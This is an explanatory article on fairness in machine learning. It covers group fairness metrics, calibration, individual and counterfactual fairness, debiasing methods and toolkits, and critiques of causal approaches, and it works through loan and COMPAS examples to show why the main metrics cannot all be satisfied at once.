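# Fairness metrics and debiasing methods in machine learning, and the "abstraction traps" critique

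## Trained models, protected groups and the three places to intervene

Research on fairness in machine learning studies trained models that help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or release before trial. Researchers ask whether such a model treats groups fairly, such as women and men or black and white defendants, and what its makers can do if it does not. They have developed fairness metrics, which are numerical tests that compare the groups, and debiasing methods, which change the data, the training or the outputs until a model passes a chosen test. Most of these metrics and methods are not specific to any line of business, and since 2019 critics have argued that they fail for that reason.

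A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or nationality, that defines the groups in question. The law restricts unequal treatment based on it, or people think such treatment is wrong.

### From past records to a decision

Most of the work concerns classifiers, models that sort cases into two classes. Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan. It starts with records of past borrowers. Each record holds features (income, years in the current job, existing debts, home district) and a label, the outcome to predict, which is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if they defaulted. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, in a simple case one weight per feature. Training adjusts these numbers until the formula's predictions match the recorded labels as closely as possible.

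The trained model turns a new applicant's features into a score, usually a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of repayment. To make a decision, the bank chooses a threshold, say 0.6, and lends to everyone whose score reaches it. It chooses the threshold separately from training, based on how much a default costs and how much a good loan earns.

S is the group a person belongs to, Y the true outcome, R the score and Ŷ (read "Y-hat") the decision, which is 1 when R reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. A positive decision is good for the applicant in lending but usually bad for the defendant in a bail hearing, where the model may predict a missed court date or a new arrest, so it helps to check what 1 means in each case.

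Crossing the true outcome with the decision gives four kinds of case, and a count of each makes up the confusion matrix:

| | Ŷ = 1 (bank lends) | Ŷ = 0 (bank refuses) |
|---|---|---|
| Y = 1 (would repay) | true positives, TP | false negatives, FN |
| Y = 0 (would default) | false positives, FP | true negatives, TN |

Several rates follow from the four counts:

- The base rate, (TP + FN) / everyone, is the share of a group that truly has the outcome.
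- The selection rate, (TP + FP) / everyone, is the share that receives the positive decision.
- The true positive rate, TP / (TP + FN), is the share of actual positives that the model marks positive.
- The false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), is the share of actual negatives that it marks positive.
- The positive predictive value, TP / (TP + FP), is the share of people marked positive who are truly positive.

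To study fairness, an analyst draws up a confusion matrix for each group and compares the rates. The formal metrics differ mainly in which rates must be equal. A bank can rarely fill in the whole matrix, because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

### How a group comes off worse

A classifier can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it, and one way this happens is through the labels. Y is meant to be the true outcome, but the data contain only what somebody measured. Arrests are used as a proxy for crimes, although police patrol some neighbourhoods more than others. Diagnoses are used as a proxy for illness, although people with poor access to doctors go undiagnosed. When the gap between the recorded and true outcomes differs by group, researchers call this label bias. A model that predicts such labels perfectly reproduces the gap.

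A model can also become biased against a group that has few records in the training data. Training minimises the total error over all records, and mistakes about such a group add little to that total, so the objective favours majorities (Pessach and Shmueli, 2020).

Proxies are features that correlate with the protected attribute and can stand in for it. Amazon found that its experimental hiring software discriminated against women, particularly for technical jobs. One suspected reason, according to Pessach and Shmueli, is that most of the historical records came from men. The software marked down résumés that contained the word "women", although no one had entered that word as a protected attribute.

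In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested how much each route matters by training ordinary classifiers on five tables and two collections of medical images. They deliberately damaged the training data, left the test data intact, and measured the gap in true positive rates between the advantaged group and the other. One of the tables was Adult, a set of 1994 US census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. With intact training data, the true positive rate for women was 8 percentage points below that for men. Removing 80% of the women from the training data widened the gap only to 9 points. Relabelling a fifth of the high-earning women as low earners widened it to 21, and relabelling all of them widened it to 55.

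Results on the other datasets were similar but less consistent. Across eight pairings of a dataset with a protected attribute, removing the disadvantaged group from the training data significantly widened the gap in two, while flipping all the group's positive labels did so in six. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that the field has worried too much about scarce data and too little about bad labels. That seems right for these datasets, but a model trained on one group probably works for another only where the features mean much the same for both. The experiments also treat the test labels as correct, regardless of any bias in the original records.

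Ceccon and colleagues also suggest that adding more people from a disadvantaged group can widen the gap between groups if their labels are even mildly biased. The evidence for this is weaker. When a fifth of the labels were flipped, leaving the group out gave a smaller gap in six of the eight pairings, but in five of those six the difference was smaller than the spread between repeated runs.

### Why deleting the protected attribute fails

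One remedy is to remove the protected attribute S from the records before training, which researchers call "fairness through unawareness" or "fairness through blindness". It has some legal appeal because US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating a person differently because of group membership, from disparate impact, which is harming a group disproportionately through a rule that looks neutral. Pessach and Shmueli observe that a model trained without S is unlikely to result in disparate treatment but may well produce disparate impact.

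Deleting a protected attribute usually doesn't remove the information it carried, because the remaining features also encode it. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) calls this redundant encoding and gives redlining as a well-known form of it. Lenders who refused business to certain neighbourhoods, generally because the residents were poor or were people of color, did not need to ask any applicant's race.

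A hypothetical town has two districts of equal size, East and West. Group *a* makes up 90% of East and 10% of West, and group *b* makes up the rest. In each group, 70% of people would repay a loan. The training labels, however, come from past loan officers, who rated 70% of group *a* but only 50% of group *b* as good risks in both districts. A model trained on these labels, with group membership as its input, scores every member of *a* at 0.70 and every member of *b* at 0.50. At a threshold of 0.6, the bank lends to everyone in *a* and no one in *b*.

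If the bank deletes the group variable but keeps the district, the score for East is 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.68, and the score for West is 0.1 × 0.70 + 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.52. The bank lends to everyone in East and no one in West, so it lends to 90% of group *a* and 10% of group *b*. The two groups repay equally well, but deleting the variable only reduces the gap in their selection rates from 100 percentage points to 80.

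Real data often encode the group at least as thoroughly. Ceccon and colleagues trained a second set of classifiers to predict the protected attribute from the other features, and measured their success by the AUC. This is the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the Adult dataset, the AUC was 0.93 for gender and 0.99 for marital status. It was above 0.99 for sex in a set of chest images, where there is no column to delete. None of the classifiers in their main experiments had the protected attribute as an input, so every gap reported above arose despite its deletion. Flipped labels did no significant harm in the two datasets where the group was hardest to predict, with an AUC below 0.7. This fits the idea that skewed labels for one group can affect decisions only if the groups can be distinguished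 from the features.

Deleting the proxies as well is difficult. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness* (2023), removing gender and race from the Adult dataset did not make the models fairer. Also removing the highly correlated features made every classifier perform worse, and some discrimination remained, which the paper attributes to non-linear proxies. Ceccon and colleagues went further and repeatedly removed the feature that best predicted the group, until the group could be predicted no better than by guessing. This reduced the harm from flipped labels, but it also discarded whatever else those features could have predicted.

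Blindness to S can also cause harm. Pessach and Shmueli imagine an employer who hires on scores in the SAT, the US college admission test, when disadvantaged candidates with about 1100 do the job as well as privileged candidates with 1400, because they faced more obstacles in reaching their score. A model with access to S could fit a separate relationship for each group. Without S, it has to fit one relationship for everyone, and the employer turns away good candidates. Deleting S from the records entirely also makes it impossible to draw up a confusion matrix for each group, so nobody can measure the unfairness that remains.

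### Three places to intervene

If deletion is not enough, somebody has to change the model's behaviour deliberately, and there are three points at which to do it.

Pre-processing changes the training data. The bank might give extra weight to the records of borrowers from the disadvantaged group who repaid, and then train as usual. In-processing changes the training procedure, for example by adding a penalty for any gap between the groups, so that the trained model is a compromise between matching the labels and closing the gap. Post-processing leaves the trained model unchanged and adjusts its outputs, for example by setting a different threshold for each group.

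The choice among the three often depends on what an organization has access to. A bank that buys scores from a vendor has access to neither the training data nor the training procedure, so it can only post-process. Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, describe this situation as common with external services. Pre-processing can in principle be used with any kind of model. In-processing acts most directly on what the model learns, but the review *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that it can require a lot of computation and is tied to a particular model.

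*Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is the largest count of such methods. It covers 341 publications on classification with tabular data, found in searches that ran to July 2022, and excludes methods that apply only to images or text. Of these publications, 123 use pre-processing, 212 in-processing and 56 post-processing, including 47 that intervene at more than one stage. The counts reflect what researchers publish, which may differ from what works or what people use.

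### From test scores to toolkits

Much of the mathematics is older than machine learning. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by employers and in federally funded programmes, and people soon asked whether the tests used by employers and universities broke the law. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the research that followed. In the 1960s T. Anne Cleary called a test biased if a single prediction line fitted to everybody was consistently too high or too low for some group. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed that groups should have equal true positive rates. By 1976 other researchers were considering equal true positive and equal true negative rates together. Machine learning researchers proposed the same two criteria in 2016.

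Work on definitions of fairness nearly stopped after 1976. Researchers had several conflicting criteria, and a number of researchers had concluded that choosing a criterion was a question of values that statistics could not answer. In 2001, Cole wrote that three decades of research had produced no analysis that showed unequivocally whether a test was fair.

The subject returned around 2009 as "discrimination-aware data mining", when computer scientists began to relabel or reweight training records and to correct the outputs of trained classifiers. Hort and colleagues count fewer than ten publications a year on debiasing from 2009 to 2016, then 20 in 2017 and 46 in 2018. The growth was probably due in part to a 2016 report by the news organisation ProPublica that COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts, was biased against black defendants.

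*AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) describes a free toolkit from IBM with more than 70 metrics and nine debiasing algorithms, for uses such as mortgage lending, hiring and prison sentencing. The user states which columns of a table hold the features, the label and the protected attribute, and which group is privileged and which label is favourable. The code is then the same whether the label records a repaid loan, a successful hire or a defendant who stayed out of trouble on bail. A fairness method is called domain-independent when, as here, one definition and one program serve all of these uses. Bellamy and colleagues acknowledge that no single metric is best in every context, and leave the choice to the user.

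Researchers also test the same methods on different kinds of prediction. Of the 324 publications with experiments in the survey by Hort and colleagues, 77% used the Adult data, 51% used the COMPAS data and 30% used a set of German credit records, so the same method is often tested on both income and reoffending. Programmers reuse the code across tasks too. Das and colleagues found 204 public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used one of 13 fairness libraries. About 70% were tutorials or exercises. The rest dealt with real-world tasks such as credit approval, the risk of reoffending, police stops, hospital stays and restaurant inspections. Public code is limited evidence of what banks and courts run in private, but it does show that people treat these methods as portable.

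Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that fairness is a property of the whole system in which people use a model, such as employment or criminal justice, not of the model alone. In their view, methods that ignore this social setting can be ineffective, inaccurate or even dangerous, and they name five "abstraction traps" into which such work falls. The user guide for Fairlearn, a community-run toolkit that does much the same job as IBM's, now covers the risks of abstracting away social context, and its worked examples are meant to avoid the traps (*Fairlearn*, 2023).

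## How fairness is measured

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply to a bank for a loan. Sixty applicants in group A and 30 in group B would repay. The bank's model approves 60 people in group A, of whom 48 would repay, and 25 in group B, of whom 20 would repay. Because the example is invented, it can include whether refused applicants would have repaid.

| | Group A, bank lends | Group A, bank refuses | Group B, bank lends | Group B, bank refuses |
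|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 48 | 12 | 20 | 10 |
| Would default | 12 | 28 | 5 | 65 |

The most common metrics each compare one or two rates between the groups:

| Metric | Rate that must be equal | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | selection rate | 60/100 = 60% | 25/100 = 25% |
| Equal opportunity | true positive rate | 48/60 = 80% | 20/30 = 67% |
| Equalized odds | true positive rate and false positive rate | 80% and 12/40 = 30% | 67% and 5/70 = 7% |
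| Predictive parity | positive predictive value | 48/60 = 80% | 20/25 = 80% |

The model passes predictive parity and fails the other three. With base rates this far apart, no imperfect model could pass all four.

### What the group metrics express

Demographic parity is the condition

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B),

where the bar means "given". Schwöbel and Remmers (2022), in *The Long Arc of Fairness*, match it to the ideal of equal representation. Analysts report the shortfall either as a difference, here 35 percentage points, or as a ratio, here 25/60 = 0.42, which is well below the four-fifths that US law on disparate impact uses as a rule of thumb. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers the metric well suited to hiring and admissions, where the law may require equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

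The formula for demographic parity does not include the true outcome Y, and the main objections follow from that. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, point out that a lender can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. If the bank kept its 60 approvals in group A and picked 60 people from group B at random, it would meet the criterion, although about 42 of the 60 borrowers from group B would default. A perfect model would approve exactly the people who would repay, 60 in group A and 30 in group B, and would therefore violate demographic parity. *Fairness Through Awareness* adds a malicious case, in which a firm deliberately picks unqualified members of a group so that it can use their failure to justify excluding the group later.

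Equal opportunity compares only the people who would repay:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = B).

The moral idea is that people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. In the example, the bank turns away one in five good borrowers from group A and one in three from group B. A perfect model always passes, which Hardt and colleagues see as a useful incentive. A bank that predicts badly for group B bears the cost of its errors and can lower that cost by collecting better data.

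Equalized odds adds the same condition for Y = 0, the people who would default. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) gives a reason for it in criminal justice. If defendants who will not reoffend get higher risk scores in one group than in another, those with the higher scores have done nothing to deserve the difference. ProPublica made this complaint about COMPAS because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. The condition is harder to interpret in lending. People who would default get a loan 30% of the time in group A and 7% in group B, but it is unclear whether a loan that someone cannot repay helps them.

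Both metrics take the recorded outcome, Y, as given. Schwöbel and Remmers describe a bank that lends only to the wealthy, who can repay from other income if an investment fails. Its decisions would be highly accurate, but people from poorer families would never get a loan that might let them start a business. When the recorded outcomes are biased, groups with equal measured error rates may also have different true error rates.

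Predictive parity reverses the conditioning:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, S = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, S = B).

Under predictive parity, approved applicants from both groups are equally likely to repay, so the bank takes no greater risk on one group than on the other. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, defended its product on this ground, and Chouldechova confirmed that COMPAS passes at the usual cut-offs. Researchers sometimes confuse this metric with equal opportunity, which compares true positive rates. For example, *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* describes predictive parity correctly in words but gives the formula for the true positive rate. In the loan example, using that formula would turn a pass (80% and 80%) into a fail (80% and 67%).

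Predictive parity covers only the people the bank approves. Among those it refuses, 12 out of 40 in group A (30%) would have repaid, compared with 10 out of 75 in group B (13%). A refusal is therefore more often a mistake in group A, even though a borrower who would repay is more likely to be refused in group B. Both results come from the same 200 people, so an analyst who reports only one can make either group look unfairly treated.

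*The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) sorts metrics into three families proposed by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan. Independence means that the decision carries no information about the group, as in demographic parity. Separation means that the decision carries no further information about the group once the true outcome is known, as in equalized odds. Sufficiency means that the group carries no further information about the outcome once the decision is known. For a yes-or-no loan decision, sufficiency requires repayment rates to be equal across groups among both approved and refused applicants, and the bank's model meets only one of these conditions.

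### Calibration and the choice of threshold

The metrics so far apply to decisions, while calibration within groups applies to the scores behind them. Suppose the model gives only three scores:

| Score | Group A applicants | of whom repay | Group B applicants | of whom repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60 | 48 | 25 | 20 |
| 0.4 | 30 | 12 | 25 | 10 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

A threshold of 0.6 produces the decisions above. The scores are calibrated within groups, because 80% of the people with a score of 0.8 repay in either group, 40% of those with 0.4 do, and nobody with 0 does. For every score r,

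P(Y = 1 | R = r, S = A) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, S = B) = r.

For calibration, Chouldechova requires only that people with the same score have the same rate of the predicted outcome in every group. Kleinberg and colleagues also require that rate to equal the score, so that a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of the outcome. They argue that without calibration, a decision-maker has a reason to treat two people with the same score differently according to their group.

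Calibration resembles predictive parity, but a calibrated score can fail predictive parity, as Chouldechova notes, because the groups may have different mixes of scores above the threshold. If the bank lowers its threshold to 0.4, it lends to 90 people in group A, of whom 60 repay (67%), and to 50 people in group B, of whom 30 repay (60%). These rates differ, so predictive parity now fails, but equal opportunity now holds because every good borrower in both groups gets a loan. The scores haven't changed and are still calibrated. A claim that a model satisfies predictive parity or equal opportunity is therefore incomplete without the threshold.

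Kleinberg and colleagues also define versions of the error-rate conditions that need no threshold. Balance for the positive class means that people who have the outcome get the same average score in each group, and balance for the negative class means the same for people who do not have it. The loan scores fail both conditions because applicants who would repay average 0.72 in group A and 0.67 in group B, and applicants who would default average 0.42 and 0.14, respectively.

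All these metrics need only three columns of data: group, true outcome, and decision or score. Hardt and colleagues call such metrics "oblivious". An auditor can apply them without seeing the features or the model, which is often the only option with a commercial product. But different mechanisms can produce identical columns, and Hardt and colleagues prove that no oblivious test can distinguish certain cases that people might well judge differently. The metrics also describe averages, so they offer little to an applicant in group B who was refused while someone similar was approved.

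### Individual fairness

Cynthia Dwork and four colleagues built a definition around that applicant in *Fairness Through Awareness*: similar people should receive similar decisions. Their classifier M assigns each person x a set of probabilities M(x), such as a 70% chance of a loan. It is fair if, for every pair of people x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Here d measures how different the two people are for the task in question, and D measures how differently the classifier treats them. With two possible decisions, D can be the difference between their chances of approval. The constraint is called a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast an output may change as the input changes.

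Suppose the distance between two loan applicants is the difference between their scores. Applicants with scores of 0.8 and 0.4 are 0.4 apart, but the bank is certain to lend to one and refuse the other, so their chances of a loan differ by 1 and the bank's rule fails the definition. A strict cut-off fails whenever people just above and just below it are nearly alike, which is why the definition allows random decisions. The bank would meet the definition if it lent to each applicant with a probability equal to their score. It would then make 90 loans on average, of which about 63 would be repaid, compared with 85 loans and 68 repaid under the cut-off.

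A classifier that gives everybody the same chance also satisfies the condition, even if it is useless. *Fairness Through Awareness* therefore treats fairness as a constraint. The lender states its losses from each kind of decision, and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the rule with the smallest expected loss among those that satisfy the condition for every pair of people.

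Choosing d is difficult. Dwork and colleagues say that justifying the assumption that such a measure is available is one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might set it, and that it should be public and open to revision. Credit scores already serve as a rough measure of this kind. Machine learning can help to compare people within one group, but comparisons across groups may need human judgement, because the same record can mean different things in different groups. Leaving group membership out of d is also a judgement because, as Schwöbel and Remmers observe, it amounts to deciding that membership is ethically irrelevant to the task.

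The choice of d also determines how much individual fairness conflicts with demographic parity. *Fairness Through Awareness* proves that, for distances from 0 to 1, the largest gap in selection rates that an individually fair rule can produce equals the "earthmover distance" between the groups. This is the average distance that members of one group would have to move for its distribution to match the other's. For the loan scores it is 0.3, so an individually fair rule can produce a gap of up to 30 percentage points, and the bank's actual gap of 35 points is too large to be individually fair under this measure. An individually fair rule can also satisfy demographic parity, but the bank would then have to either give all 200 applicants the same chance or sometimes prefer a lower score to a higher one.

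Now suppose the bank compares applicants by their rank within their own group, so that the tenth-best applicant in A counts as identical to the tenth-best in B. An individually fair rule must then treat those two alike, so it selects from both groups at equal rates. Dwork and colleagues connect this kind of adjustment with one argument for affirmative action, which is that existing measures miss potential that people had no chance to develop.

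As of February 2026, researchers disagreed about the nature of the conflict between individual and group fairness. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* calls the two notions mathematically incompatible except in trivial cases. It argues that if a model's predictions differ between groups, any correction of the outputs that achieves demographic parity must depend on the group, so two people with identical features and scores can receive different decisions. This assumes a measure of similarity that ignores group membership. The review also reports the opposing view of the philosopher and computer scientist Reuben Binns, who attributes such conflicts to unstated moral and empirical assumptions about the setting. The loan example seems to support Binns on the source of the conflict, since a different d removes it. Once a bank has committed to a particular d,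 though, the mathematical limit still applies.

The review lists 16 works that address both group and individual fairness. Most of the methods add two penalties to the training objective, one for gaps between groups and one for inconsistency between similar people, and let the user set the weights. The review finds little guidance on how to choose those weights or match them to legal or social requirements. Individual fairness also remains rarer in practice than group metrics, largely because similarity is hard to specify.

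### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, compare each person with a hypothetical version of the same person. A decision is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. To work out what would have been different, they need a causal model, which is a diagram of what influences what, with an equation for each arrow. One of their examples concerns car insurance:

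```
  S  ─────►  X  ◄─────  U  ─────►  Y
 race     red car   aggressive  accidents
                     driving
```

In a hypothetical example, aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group prefer red cars too, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer can see each driver's race and car color but not how aggressively they drive. If it charges more for red cars, it overcharges that group.

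The calculation has three steps. Suppose a driver's taste for red cars is X = S + U, where S is 1 for the group that favours them and 0 for everyone else. First, the analyst infers the hidden factor from what is known: a driver with S = 1 and X = 3 must have U = 2. Second, the analyst sets S to 0. Third, the analyst recomputes everything downstream of S, which gives X = 2. A premium based on X would change from 3 to 2, so it is unfair, while a premium based on U would stay at 2. In symbols, for any group s and any alternative s′,

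P(Ŷ(S←s) = y | X = x, S = s) = P(Ŷ(S←s′) = y | X = x, S = s),

where S←s′ means that the model sets S to s′ and U keeps the values inferred for this person. The insurer needs to know S in order to compute U = X − S. Deleting race from the data would create the unfairness here.

A decision always satisfies counterfactual fairness if it uses only factors that group membership does not cause. The definition is much stricter than equal opportunity. Kusner and colleagues consider a world in which prejudiced employers turn away some qualified workers, who then default on their loans. Because group membership is a cause of default there, even a perfect forecast of default is not counterfactually fair, although it would satisfy equal opportunity. The bank would have to base its decisions on something like the applicant's underlying qualifications, which it cannot observe.

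Kusner and colleagues tried counterfactual fairness on a survey of 21,790 US law students, predicting first-year grades from race, sex, admission test scores and earlier grades. They assumed that race and sex affect all the grades and scores, so their fair models could use none of these directly. One model estimated a hidden "knowledge" variable, and the other used the part of each score that race and sex did not explain. The typical error was 0.873 with all the features, and 0.929 and 0.918 for the two fair models. This increase of 5 to 6% is small, but the test of fairness assumed that their causal diagram was correct. They acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, and that even experiments on every variable could not in general settle which is right.

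Researchers also disagree about how much causal modeling adds. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that every counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial change makes any algorithm with demographic parity counterfactually fair. In tests on several datasets, two simple benchmarks beat three existing counterfactual methods on fairness, accuracy and speed. The first claim holds when the hidden factors have the same distribution in each group, because a decision based only on those factors then has the same distribution in each group too. It need not hold when group and hidden factors are correlated. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the equivalence.

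### Can race or sex be switched?

A more basic objection is that the hypothetical person may make no sense. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues against measuring discrimination as the effect of changing the race of "otherwise identical" people. Kohler-Hausmann objects that this approach misdescribes what race is, whereas the usual objection is that nobody can carry out such a change. On this view, calling an act discriminatory both describes and condemns it, so a causal effect cannot establish discrimination without an account of what racial categories are and a moral theory of what is fair given those categories.

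Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, direct the argument at causal diagrams. These depend on an assumption called modularity, which means that one can change any single arrow without changing the others. Their first example is religion. A diagram might show "Catholic" as a cause of attending Sunday Mass and of believing in the Pope's infallibility, but these practices and beliefs are part of what being Catholic is. If all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, the category would have changed, and it would be a mistake to go on calculating the effects of "Catholic" as before. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann call such relations constitutive rather than causal, and compare the change to removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule, after which it is no longer water.

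Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use a well-known case from the 1970s to question how causal diagrams treat sex. The University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of the men who applied to its graduate schools and 35% of the women. The gap disappeared within departments, because women had applied more often to departments that were harder to get into. The standard diagram of this case has one arrow from sex to admission and another from sex to choice of department. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the expectation that mathematics is for men is part of what sex means as a social status. In their view, an analyst who holds choice of department fixed to isolate the effect of sex is asking about a category that doesn't exist in our society.

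This objection applies most clearly to tests that change only the entry for race or sex in a person's record. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* uses such a test as its counterfactual definition. The test is weak anyway, because a model that never receives the protected attribute passes automatically. Kusner and colleagues let everything that race affects change too, so they do not assume that all else stays fixed. They still rely on modularity, because their equations must hold after race is changed.

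Kusner and colleagues consider it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They treat "changing race" as shorthand for many smaller changes, each of which might be feasible even if nobody could make them all at once. For example, experimenters who put different names on identical job applications change the race that an employer perceives. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) say the predominant interpretation in causal inference research is that the effect of race means the effect of perceived race. This interpretation suits a recruiter reading a CV better than a lending model, because much of the disadvantage in a bank's data arose before anyone at the bank perceived an applicant's race.

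Another reply is to use path-specific effects. The analyst draws a causal diagram, decides which routes from the protected attribute to the decision are unfair, and requires that no influence flow along them. If the route through choice of department is fair, the Berkeley figures show little sign of discrimination. If it is unfair, perhaps because women were steered away from some subjects, the nine-point gap counts against the university. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) grants that this approach might in theory meet Kohler-Hausmann's demand to account for how race works in society, but objects that the analyst still changes race at the top of a diagram and traces the effects downward.

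Path-specific effects remove the need to hold everything else fixed, and they make the moral judgement explicit, since someone has to say which routes are fair and why. But they rely on modularity even more heavily than the original definition does, because the analyst has to block one route while leaving the others unchanged. If choice of department partly constitutes sex as a social category, the two routes at Berkeley were never separate. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would keep the diagrams but redraw them to show what makes up a category, so that people can argue about which practices wrong its members. Such a diagram might inform a court or a regulator, but a bank could not use it to compute a number for its 200 applicants.

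## Why the main metrics cannot all be satisfied at once

The bank's model in the loan example satisfies predictive parity but not equal opportunity or equalized odds. In 2016, the same pattern in COMPAS scores set off a public dispute. Researchers soon proved that this pattern is almost unavoidable for an imperfect score when base rates differ between groups.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS rates defendants from 1 to 10 by how likely they are to reoffend. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) used data from Broward County, Florida, to argue that the scores were racially biased. The county used them mainly to decide whether to hold defendants in jail before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts for defendants with two years of follow-up. The reporters treated any score above 4 as "higher risk" and a new arrest within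 two years as reoffending.

| | Black, higher risk | Black, low risk | White, higher risk | White, low risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 1,369 | 532 | 505 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend | 805 | 990 | 349 | 1,139 |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants had been rated higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 48% of white defendants had been rated low risk, compared with 28% of Black defendants.

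Northpointe argued in its defence that its scores satisfied predictive parity. ProPublica's own counts roughly support this, since 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants rated higher risk reoffended.

Both calculations were right because they divide the same people by different totals. The 805 Black defendants wrongly rated higher risk were 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, but 37% of those rated higher risk. The 349 white defendants wrongly rated higher risk were 23% of the white defendants who did not reoffend, but 41% of those rated higher risk. The totals differ so much because the groups had different base rates of reoffending, 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

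### The identity behind the conflict

Chouldechova showed that these rates are tied together by arithmetic. Write p for a group's base rate, and PPV, TPR and FPR for its positive predictive value, true positive rate and false positive rate. Among the people a model marks positive, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive, so

FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

The number of true positives, TP, is TPR times the number of actual positives. Dividing both sides by the number of actual negatives turns FP into the false positive rate. The ratio of actual positives to actual negatives is p/(1 − p), which gives

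FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR.

In the loan example, group A has p = 0.6, PPV = 0.8 and TPR = 0.8, so its false positive rate is 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.30. Group B has p = 0.3, PPV = 0.8 and TPR = 0.667, so its rate is 0.429 × 0.25 × 0.667 = 0.071. Both rates match the direct counts of 12/40 and 5/70.

If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV, the first factor differs between them and the second does not, so the groups cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same true positive rate. If the bank equalized error rates by matching group B to group A's true positive rate of 80% and false positive rate of 30%, it would approve 24 of the 30 good borrowers in group B and 21 of the 70 bad ones. Only 53% of its loans to group B would then be repaid, compared with 80% in group A.

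In the COMPAS data, the odds of reoffending, p/(1 − p), were 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. Even with equal PPV and equal true positive rates, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS also correctly labeled a larger share of Black reoffenders as high risk. The difference in base rates made some imbalance unavoidable, but it did not have to be in the false positive rates. COMPAS could in principle have had equal PPV and equal false positive rates if it had missed many more Black reoffenders.

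The conflict disappears if base rates are equal. It also disappears for a model with no false positives, because PPV is then 1 and both sides of the identity are zero. Such a model need not be perfect. For example, a cautious bank might approve half the good borrowers in each group and nobody else, which gives a TPR of 50%, an FPR of 0% and a PPV of 100% in both groups. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, add a third exception, a useless model with no true positives, and prove that there are no others. Summaries of the result often list only equal base rates and perfect prediction as exceptions, which is too narrow for this version.

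### The version for scores

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. Calibration within groups, balance for the positive class and balance for the negative class can all hold only if prediction is perfect, meaning the features determine every person's outcome, or if the groups have equal base rates. When base rates are equal, giving everyone the base rate as their score always satisfies all three conditions, though that score is not very informative.

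The proof is short enough to run on the loan example. Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to the number of people who repay: 60 in group A and 30 in group B. Let y be the average score of people who would repay and x the average score of people who would default. Balance makes both the same in each group, so

- group A: 60y + 40x = 60
- group B: 30y + 70x = 30

The only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, so every good borrower scores 1 and every bad one scores 0. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same, and many other pairs of x and y would solve them.

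This theorem also applies to the cautious bank with no false positives. Among the people it refuses, 43% of group A would have repaid, compared with only 18% of group B, so a refusal implies a different chance of repayment in each group. Calibration does not allow this difference, although predictive parity does.

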